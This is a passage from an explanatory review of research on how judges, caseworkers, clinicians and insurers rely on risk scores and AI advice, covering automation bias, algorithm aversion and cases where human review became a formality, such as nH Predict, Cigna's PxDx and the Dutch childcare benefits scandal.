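Haim and Vaithianathan studied a different county, in the western United States, which introduced a score from 1 to 20 in December 2021. Small teams met for an hour to consider up to four referrals, leaving about 15 minutes for each. Because of a technical limitation, the score could appear in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. Managers told teams to treat the score as one more piece of information.

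The researchers had about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each a child named in a referral. They report modest effects, with teams investigating fewer low-risk families and sending more of them to a less intrusive kind of assessment. But their main estimates use far fewer observations, and they contradict themselves about low-risk families. In the abstract, they say that the tool reduced investigations of these families, but in one passage of the results they attribute its overall effect to an increase in such investigations.

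The table shows the estimated change in the chance of investigation, in percentage points, calculated from the researchers' models with the most controls.

| Risk category | When the team leader used the score (6,845 observations) | When the score was available (22,792 observations) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −1.8 | −3.7 |
| Low | −9.1 | −4.0 |
| Medium | −8.6 | −2.2 |
| High | −4.2 | +4.8 |
| Very high | −1.7 | +1.6 |

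Both models suggest fewer investigations of low-risk families, but their results differ for high-risk ones. Team leaders chose when to consult the score, so the first model's estimates partly reflect the kinds of cases they chose. The second model's estimates are more useful because the score's availability depended on the time of the meeting. They suggest that teams may have investigated more high-risk families when they could see the score, although according to the abstract the effects did not extend to those families.

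Even the second comparison has a serious weakness. After the tool arrived, teams chose to investigate 48% of referrals in the morning and 37% in the afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan could not tell how much of this difference the score caused, because they lacked reliable labels for morning and afternoon sessions before the tool arrived and so could not measure the earlier difference. They describe their method as difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between two groups, but acknowledge in their limitations section that the unreliable timestamps made such a design impossible.

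Referrals just above the boundary between high and very high risk, where the display changed from orange to red, were more likely to lead to an investigation than referrals just below it. The county had not prescribed an action for either colour, but staff may have read red as a recommendation to investigate. Moving between most other risk categories had no clear effect on investigations.

Grimon and Mills's randomised trial in Colorado is stronger evidence about this kind of tool. Besides the fall in injuries, they found smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities in child-protection interventions. The trial can't show whether these benefits would last for years.

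### Influence that fades

Several researchers have found that a tool's influence declines over time. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges appeared to use the risk scores less as time passed. Stevenson's earlier study of Kentucky, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that the 2011 law changed how judges set bail, but that the changes eroded as judges returned to old habits. Haim and Vaithianathan also say that the effects in the county they studied were strongest in the first months, although they give no table of the decline.

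In the child-protection county, team leaders consulted the score more often over time even as its influence fell, so they do not seem to have stopped paying attention to it. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that they may have looked at it without acting on it, or learned to judge families in a similar way themselves. The predictions may also have become less accurate as conditions changed after the pandemic.

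The same workers could serve in both morning and afternoon sessions. If they had learned to think like the tool in the morning, this could have affected their decisions in the afternoon, and the difference between sessions would then understate the tool's influence. Haim and Vaithianathan doubt that this happened during their study, because staff screened referrals only a few times a month. It is more plausible in Dane County if one judge heard all the cases, since that judge would have seen hundreds of printouts.

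Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by comparing decisions with those of similar staff who had never used the tool, or by removing the tool and seeing whether decisions returned to the old pattern. Without such a test, a fading effect is weak evidence that people are deciding independently again.

### Why the Kentucky effect looks so large

The Kentucky increase of 30 to 40% looks much larger than the effects elsewhere partly because it is relative to a low base. The table shows it beside the results from Dane County.

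| Cases | Share already getting the recommended decision | Change in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, all low and moderate risk | 31% | +15 | About 50% |
| Kentucky, at the cut-off | 16% | +4.6 to +6.2 | 30–40% |
| Dane County, cash bail recommended | 43% | +8 | 19% |
| Dane County, signature bond recommended | 85% | +3 | 4% |

The effect at Kentucky's cut-off is similar in percentage points to the one in Dane County. The 15-point effect across all low- and moderate-risk cases is larger, but part of it may come from judges paying more attention to the risk levels.

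The tool's recommendations also differed more from judges' usual decisions in Kentucky than in Dane County. Kentucky recommended leniency in 90% of cases, while judges had been lenient in only about a third. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the tool in 70% of cases without seeing it. Kentucky's recommendations also all pushed judges in the same direction, so their effects added up. Dane County's pushed some defendants towards cash bail and others away from it, so the total use of cash bail was almost unchanged.

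Who makes the recommendation may matter too. Kentucky's came from the legislature, and a judge who followed it could point to the law if a released defendant committed a crime. Dane County's was a page of advice that the judge could ignore. When the judge and the tool disagreed, the tool usually recommended the harsher decision, so it offered little protection to a judge who preferred to release someone.

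Greiner and colleagues report that few judges looked at the printout at later bail reviews in Dane County. One judge who did look at it considered the scores and the record of missed hearings but gave little weight to the recommendation. In the college admissions experiment, where officers saw a score without a recommended decision, changing the score also had little measurable effect.

Differences in research methods explain some of the remaining variation. After Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the PSA and changed related policies, it released more defendants without an increase in missed hearings or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. Because the policies changed too, the increase in releases can't be credited to the score alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a 2019 review by Viljoen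 and colleagues, who combined 22 observational studies and found that risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. That would lower an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

These explanations reconcile the results but don't show which one matters most. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, a court could show every judge the same score and add a recommended action in a random half of cases. It could then vary whether the recommendation came from the legislature or a software vendor, to test whether judges respond to the advice itself or to the protection it gives them.

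## Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias means following an automated aid when the available information should have led the person to reject its advice. People also make the opposite mistake and reject advice they should have followed. Field studies of judges and caseworkers mostly measure how often people follow a tool, not whether they were right to follow it. Experiments can show this because researchers know the correct answer in each case and can choose when the tool gets it wrong.

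### Errors of commission and omission

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. Some had an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that wasn't burning, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. Of these pilots, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

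These pilots made an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong prompt. An error of omission is a failure to act because no prompt appeared. For example, if no alarm sounds, a pilot flying on autopilot might not correct a drift in altitude, even though the altimeter shows it. A child-protection worker would make the same kind of error if she overlooked a serious injury in a report because the family had a low score.

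Either error counts as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the tool's output. Jovchevski and colleagues take this to mean evidence that someone with the right training could have recognised as contradictory if she had made the effort. A file she had no time to open doesn't count. A judge who follows a wrong score has made a mistake, but she hasn't shown automation bias if nothing available to her contradicted the score.

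Researchers disagree about what causes automation bias. Mosier and Linda Skitka thought that people used automated prompts to avoid the effort of looking for information. Others blame excessive trust in machines. In a 2000 study, Skitka and colleagues found only a weak link between errors of commission and the belief that computers make better decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues think each explanation is right about some cases. They use "weak automation bias" for cases where someone doesn't check the evidence, and "strong automation bias" for cases where someone considers the contrary evidence and follows the tool anyway.

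### What automation bias is not

Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, which leads people to notice fewer malfunctions than they would if they did the task by hand. It overlaps with weak automation bias, but complacency leads to wrong decisions only when the system malfunctions. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information, whether it is a machine's output, a colleague's opinion or an irrelevant number.

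People may also follow a tool that they don't believe. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not find risk tools such as COMPAS particularly reliable but preferred to use them to reduce their own professional risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who depart from an AI's advice may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Training a doctor to check the AI more carefully won't help if she already knows it is wrong but follows it for fear of being sued.

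Justified reliance is hard to distinguish from automation bias, because someone who sensibly trusts a good tool will still follow it when it is wrong.

### When following the tool is the best policy

Suppose a tool answers 90% of yes-or-no cases correctly, an official answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| | Official right | Official wrong | Total |
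|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Tool wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The official and the tool disagree in 260 cases (26%), and the tool is right in 180 of those (69%). If the official always follows the tool, she is right 900 times. This adds 80 errors that she would not have made alone but avoids 180 that she would have. A researcher who looked only at the 80 might diagnose automation bias, although the official could not do better without some way of telling those cases from the other 180.

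As in the broken-leg argument, overriding the tool helps only if more than half of her overrides are right. If she chose them at random from the cases where she disagrees with it, only 31% would be right.

In practice, the same cases are often difficult for both people and tools, which strengthens the argument for following the tool. If both were wrong in 60 cases instead of 20, they would disagree in only 180, and the tool would be right in 78% of those.

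Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a tool can be rational, particularly when it reliably outperforms people on tasks they can't check. They see weak automation bias as negligence, because someone who fails to check the tool's output in a high-stakes job exposes others to a risk she could have avoided. They object to strong automation bias because it interferes with people's ability to act on their own reasons and with their duty to exercise judgement.

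In one example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI system rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that its data include too few people with irregular work, yet he defers to it because it has usually been accurate. This is a convincing case of automation bias because he had a specific reason to distrust the rating.

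### Two measures of reliance

From a person's first answers, the advice and her final answers, researchers can calculate two measures:

- **Adoption of correct advice** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where she was first wrong and the tool was right.
- **Resistance to wrong advice** is the share of cases in which she keeps the right answer, out of those where she was first right and the tool was wrong.

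Schemmer and colleagues introduced these measures in 2022 as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. If a is the official's adoption rate and r her resistance rate, and she never changes an answer that the tool agrees with, the number of cases she gets right in the example is

720 + 180a + 80r

| How the official responds to disagreement | Adoption of correct advice | Resistance to wrong advice | Right answers in 1,000 cases |
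|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 100% | 0% | 900 |
| Never follows it | 0% | 100% | 800 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 850 |
| Can sometimes tell who is right | 80% | 40% | 896 |
| Can tell more often | 90% | 50% | 922 |

If an official can't tell good advice from bad, the percentage of correct advice she adopts and the percentage of wrong advice she resists add up to 100%. A higher total means she has some ability to tell them apart, but it may not be enough to improve on the tool. The official who adopts 80% of correct advice and resists 40% of wrong advice still does slightly worse than one who copies the tool every time.

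Changing how a tool presents its advice can make people more likely to follow correct advice but less likely to reject wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people followed correct advice more often when the explanation included examples than when it only described the features behind the prediction. But people shown examples rejected wrong advice less often than people who received no explanation.

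An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people reject wrong advice less often. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to follow advice in general, which raises the overall score when most of the advice is right.

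### Wrong suggestions on medical images

Radiology provides striking evidence of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

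| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm, because it also includes any help the radiologists got from correct suggestions.

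The table also shows that the radiologists made the opposite mistake, departing from about a fifth of the correct suggestions. If these rates held across all 40 images in the second set, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time and the very experienced ones about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have given 70%, so the inexperienced group would have done better by doing that, even though it followed too much wrong advice.

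The experiment was an unusually hard test. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the AI was simulated and that the figures can't be applied directly to practice.

*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes a smaller study of a commercial tool. Ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, read the same images with the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI missed. Readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less with the AI.

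These were errors of omission, and the evidence was available to the readers, who had caught most of the cancers on their own. The AI's false alarms did not have the same effect. When the AI wrongly flagged healthy patients, readers correctly found no cancer in 39% of cases, up from 21% without it. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only ten readers and they always used the AI in the second round.

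False alarms may do more harm when readers are inexperienced. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging blood vessels. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

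### Pathologists who changed their minds

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of that threshold. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task on the same images with an AI's help.

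In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, participants switched to the AI's side of the cutoff, which corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. The researchers divided 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of about 7%. The 560 include estimates that were wrong to begin with and cases where the AI was right, so the share of initially correct estimates that gave way to wrong advice must have been higher, although people sometimes describe the 7% as that share.

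Rosbach and colleagues compare their result with a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, which reported rates of 6% to 11% for this kind of error in other medical fields. However, the AI may not have caused some of the 38 changes. A pathologist who estimates 27% one day might estimate 23% two weeks later, and nobody in the experiment repeated the task without the AI's help.

Jovchevski and colleagues treat all 38 as strong automation bias, because the participants had formed a correct view and then abandoned it. They reject the objection that someone unsure of her own estimate might reasonably defer, arguing that whether trust is excessive depends on how good the system is. But a bad outcome doesn't show that the trust was excessive. The official who always follows the 90% accurate tool would abandon 80 correct answers in every 1,000 cases, even though that is the best policy available to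 her.

Someone's reason for changing a judgement is better evidence of automation bias than the change itself. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they revised their ratings after seeing an AI's output. Some said it drew their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When only their confidence had changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A trainee who looks again and sees the abnormality has used the AI to find evidence, rather than accepting its conclusion on trust.

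### How far people move towards advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far someone moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI's estimate is 40% and she settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5 because she moved halfway towards the AI's estimate. Using a version of this measure, Rosbach and colleagues found an average weight of 0.49 when participants had no time limit and 0.55 when they had ten seconds. Automation bias was no more common under time pressure, but when participants adopted the AI's mistakes, their estimates were further from the truth than without a time limit.

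*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, describes this movement as anchoring. It also notes that people in other studies typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, and that going halfway is generally sensible when the advice is independent and well intentioned. Moving about halfway (a weight of about 0.5) is therefore weak evidence of error. The AI also made the estimates more accurate on average. Participants who were more experienced or more confident in their unaided estimates relied on it less.

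### Clinicians who ignore good advice

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four experiments in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final diagnosis. It reports a total of 330 clinicians, although the samples it lists add up to 314. The final diagnosis matched the AI's in 79% of cases, but clinicians changed their diagnosis in only 8%, so most of the agreement existed before they saw the advice.

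The table shows roughly how often clinicians made each mistake compared with how often they avoided it. A figure below 1 means they usually avoided it.

| Images | Clinicians | Diagnoses changed | Gave in to wrong advice, relative to resisting it | Rejected correct advice, relative to adopting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 8% | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 24% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
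| Heart traces | 21 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 6% | 0.02 | 6.94 |

In all four experiments, clinicians usually resisted wrong advice. But the radiologists reading knee scans rejected correct advice about seven times as often as they adopted it. The figure of 0.02 for these radiologists looks too low, since the figures for groups defined by seniority and type of AI support range from 0.06 to 0.22. All of these figures are well below 1.

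Campagner and colleagues suggest an information campaign to persuade the radiologists of the AI's potential. But the radiologists would have gained little by simply trusting it more. The AI was right in 80% of cases and the radiologists, on their own, in 79%. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right in just over half of their disagreements, so a radiologist who couldn't tell which of them was right would lose almost nothing by keeping her own answer.

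All the clinicians had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which may also have encouraged resistance. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, the veterinary radiologists who had to do this changed fewer than 1% of their diagnoses.

A larger experiment, by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, provides stronger evidence that radiologists underuse AI. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. They gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own readings, and treated the two as independent evidence even though both were based on the same image.

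### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion means giving algorithmic advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, often after seeing it make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described it in 2015, after finding that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it predicted better than a person. In a 2017 forecasting experiment by Prahl and Van Swol, a single visible error made people rely much less on an algorithm's advice, while a similar error by a human adviser had little effect.

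Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The two findings are compatible, since these participants had generally not seen the algorithm fail. Experts in the research gave the algorithm's advice less weight than other people did, which made their answers less accurate.

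People can be more likely to follow advice simply because it is labelled as coming from an AI. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants decided whether to cooperate with another player. Among those who thought the other player was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice. This rose to 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended cooperation, but advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

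People may like having an algorithm and still not follow it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 300 participants set prices for competing firms, and the firm with the lower price won all the customers. One group could hand over pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, another could use its suggestions but override them, and a third had no algorithm. On average, 53% adopted the algorithm when they had to give up control, compared with 82% when they could override it.

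Participants who kept control often rejected the algorithm's suggestions. When it recommended the price that would maximize the firms' combined profit, they followed it in 50% to 79% of rounds, depending on the game. Each firm earned 120 units per round when both had handed control to the algorithm, but an average of 69 when both used it only for suggestions.

Normann and colleagues see this as a possible form of algorithm aversion, in which people accept the tool but reject its advice. Some participants may instead have overridden the algorithm to undercut their rival and win all the customers for a round. The overrides also kept prices low, which would benefit real customers. In a 2018 forecasting study with no rival to undercut, Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its output, but their adjustments made the forecasts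 less accurate.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

An official's overall rate of following an algorithm's advice can look reasonable even if she treats groups differently. She might accept a high risk score for a member of an ethnic minority without question, but look for reasons to override the same score for someone else. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence, and tested for it in experiments in the Netherlands published in 2023.

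In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice about a person when it matched a stereotype of that person's group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the experiment with civil servants. They suggest that officials had become more alert to the problem after a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities' use of an algorithm had led to discrimination. The researchers did not find in any of their experiments that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert.

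Selective adherence by officials is therefore plausible, but these experiments don't establish it. To detect it in an agency, researchers would have to calculate adoption and resistance separately for each group.

### Why laboratories and courts give different results

Judges often depart from risk tools, while radiologists in some experiments follow most of the wrong suggestions they see. This difference is partly due to what researchers can measure. In an experiment, they know which suggestions are wrong and can include many of them. In the British mammography study, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers. Court records rarely show whether a recommendation was wrong, because of selective labels. A judge who overrides three recommendations in ten might still follow most of the bad ones, so frequent overrides don't rule out automation bias.

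The participants also differ in experience. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used novices, who have little knowledge of their own to check the advice against. Judges decide similar cases every day and have usually formed habits before they start using a tool. Experience explains only part of the difference, though, because the British readers had plenty of it and still missed cancers when the AI did.

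The tasks also differ. A radiologist and an AI both assess whether the patient has cancer, but a judge may have aims other than reducing risk, as Virginia's judges did with young defendants. Experiments in which each case has one correct answer leave out this reason for disagreeing with an algorithm.

Some tools are also easier to check than others. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County could compare a faulty score with the family's records, but a radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a scan may have only the same scan to check it against.

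## When human review is a formality

To address worries about automated decisions, laws and company policies often require a person to review the result. Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, information, time and competence to change the result. If any of these is missing, the review is a formality, however careful and fair-minded the reviewer is. A reviewer who can't open the file, or can't act on what is in it, may let every mistake through even without automation bias.

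Existing definitions tend to leave something out. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a 2018 warning by Wagner and colleagues that people may "rubber stamp" decisions when they lack "time, context or skills", a list that omits authority. In guidelines from the same year, the EU's data protection regulators ask for a reviewer who has authority and competence and considers all the relevant data, but don't mention time.

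### How an institution can remove each condition

An institution can take away a reviewer's authority without changing her formal powers. It might require a supervisor's approval for every override, or give worse performance ratings to staff who depart from the tool. It can withhold information by showing a score without reasons, or by replacing a file with a summary, as some tools for asylum caseworkers do. It can also assign a case to someone without the relevant expertise. An eye doctor, for example, may read a stroke patient's notes and still not know whether he needs daily physiotherapy.

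Of the conditions that meaningful review depends on, time is the easiest to remove, because a manager only has to assign more cases. Suppose an official must review 300 recommendations in a working day of seven and a half hours, which gives her 90 seconds for each. If a proper reading takes 15 minutes, she can read at most 30 files and has to sign the rest unread. If the tool is wrong in 60 of the 300 cases and she picks files at random, she will see about 6 of the errors, and about 54 will remain even if she corrects every one she sees.

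Two lawsuits against American insurers and a scandal in the Netherlands show how these conditions can fail, or allegedly have failed. Not all of the systems involved make predictions.

| Case | What the system does | Main allegation | What a court or official inquiry has found |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | Forecasts how long a patient will stay in a nursing home | The forecast took the place of doctors' decisions about coverage | Nothing yet on whether the forecast decided coverage |
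| Cigna's PxDx | Applies a fixed rule to the codes on a claim | Doctors denied claims in bulk without reading them | Nothing yet on whether doctors really reviewed the claims |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Forecast which applications were risky, while a fixed rule set repayments | Officials treated innocent families as fraudsters | Unlawful discrimination and breaches of basic legal principles |

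### UnitedHealth's predicted discharge dates

UnitedHealth is the largest provider of Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home by comparing the patient with six million earlier ones.

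UnitedHealth Group says that doctors control denials. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, who can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians who serve as medical directors and, according to the company, never rely on nH Predict to deny care. But the company accepts that coordinators use nH Predict's forecast to help schedule reviews of a patient's stay, so even by its own account the forecast can affect when a case reaches a doctor who can end payment.

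Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT described more pressure to follow the tool in a 2023 series, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. In 2022, according to confidential documents, the coordinators, whom the series calls case managers, had to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict forecast. In 2023 the target was 1%. It applied to a coordinator's patients as a group, so if the tool forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101.

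One coordinator had 27 patients, and as many as 40 in a recent week. If the tool allotted 17 days to each of 27 patients, the 1% target would allow fewer than five extra days in total. One patient who caught pneumonia could use up all of them.

The coordinators could still ask for more days, but former employees said that doing so put their jobs at risk. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this target, and for filing documents late. UnitedHealth replied that the target was one of several measures, that it did not apply to the care of individual patients, and that medical directors based denials on Medicare's criteria. Ross and Herman interviewed only three former employees, too few to show how thousands of coordinators behaved, but the company does not dispute that the target existed.

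It is harder to establish whether the doctors decided independently. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, although she could not dress or use the toilet without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate in arguing that she no longer qualified. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that it owed her for more than three weeks of care. The ruling did not establish how naviHealth's doctors usually reached their decisions.

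Overall denial rates don't show whether human review is a formality either. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) reports that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, denied 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. In early tests of one model, reviews became faster and denials rose. According to minutes of a company meeting, the extra denials were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The investigators called the figures troubling whether they resulted from technology or from people's discretion.

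UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023. But two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) report in a letter to UnitedHealth that the company denied 12.9% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, slightly more than the 12.6% in 2022. If UnitedHealth's account is right, the company did not need nH Predict's forecasts to keep denying requests at about the same rate.

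The senators also report that federal inspectors found UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of these denials when someone appealed. This is strong evidence that the first review failed in the appealed cases, whatever part software played, but it does not give an error rate for all denials. The same problem affects the "90% error rate" often attributed to nH Predict. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the figure is the alleged share of appeals that succeeded, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For every 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no evidence about the other 99,800 denials.

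The lawsuit began in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old whose family paid for nearly a year of care after his coverage ended. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the contract-based claims proceed, because UnitedHealth's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to supplant doctors' decisions and on how it evaluated coordinators. The court did not decide whether the tool determined coverage. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients, and the case will not be ready for trial until about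 December 2027.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna's PxDx system checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the test or treatment; it does not make forecasts. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors could reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files. According to Becker's summary of the investigation, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

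A former Cigna official who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that colleagues thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", but the company's lawyers approved it. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings. In its answer to the lawsuit that followed, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Applying some fixed rules may not require a doctor. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, reading the file won't change the answer. But a doctor who read the file might notice that the clinic had entered the wrong code or that the patient had an unusual reason for the test, and she can't do that in 1.2 seconds. If the reported figures are right, the people who chose the accepted diagnoses had already made the decision.

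The plaintiffs allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna's doctors denied thousands of claims "without meaningful medical review". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed some of the plaintiffs' claims in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge let others proceed because Cigna's requirements called for a doctor to evaluate the need for care. In both American cases, the surviving claims depend heavily on the insurer's own commitment to human review. By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained in the Cigna case. They and the company asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The evidence was still incomplete, and the court had not ruled on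 whether the plaintiffs could represent other patients.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error or fraud, and officials checked the riskiest by hand. These officials could review a family's file, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they received no explanation of why the family's score was high.

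The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. O’Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, argues that its system treated dual nationality and low income as signs of deceit. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had used nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way, and later fined it €2.75 million.

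The fixed repayment rule also did much of the harm. Officials could demand that a family repay a full year's benefit because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. They believed the law did not let them ask for less, and the country's highest administrative court supported this interpretation until October 2019. Even an official with enough time, a complete file and a full understanding of the risk model would have lacked the authority to reduce the demand.

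O'Sullivan blames the design of the system, but people also made damaging decisions without it. Investigators sometimes suspected a childcare agency of fraud and then treated every parent who used it as a suspect. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found that ministers, parliament, officials and judges had all contributed to violations of basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month, and the state was still compensating families in 2026.

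### Who takes the blame

A review that is only a formality can also determine who takes the blame when a decision goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to a failure takes the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

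One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had not realised that a valve was stuck open. But a light on their control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The operators were responsible for the plant but lacked information they needed to run it.

Lynch was in a similar position at naviHealth, where patients' relatives screamed at her about denials, although a doctor made the final decision and her managers set the target. But the patients are suing the companies rather than people like her.

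A tool can also protect its user from blame, as Albright thinks the legislature's recommendations did for Kentucky's judges. But it doesn't protect a reviewer whose employer tells her to use her own judgement, then gives her 90 seconds a case.

### When a score counts as the decision

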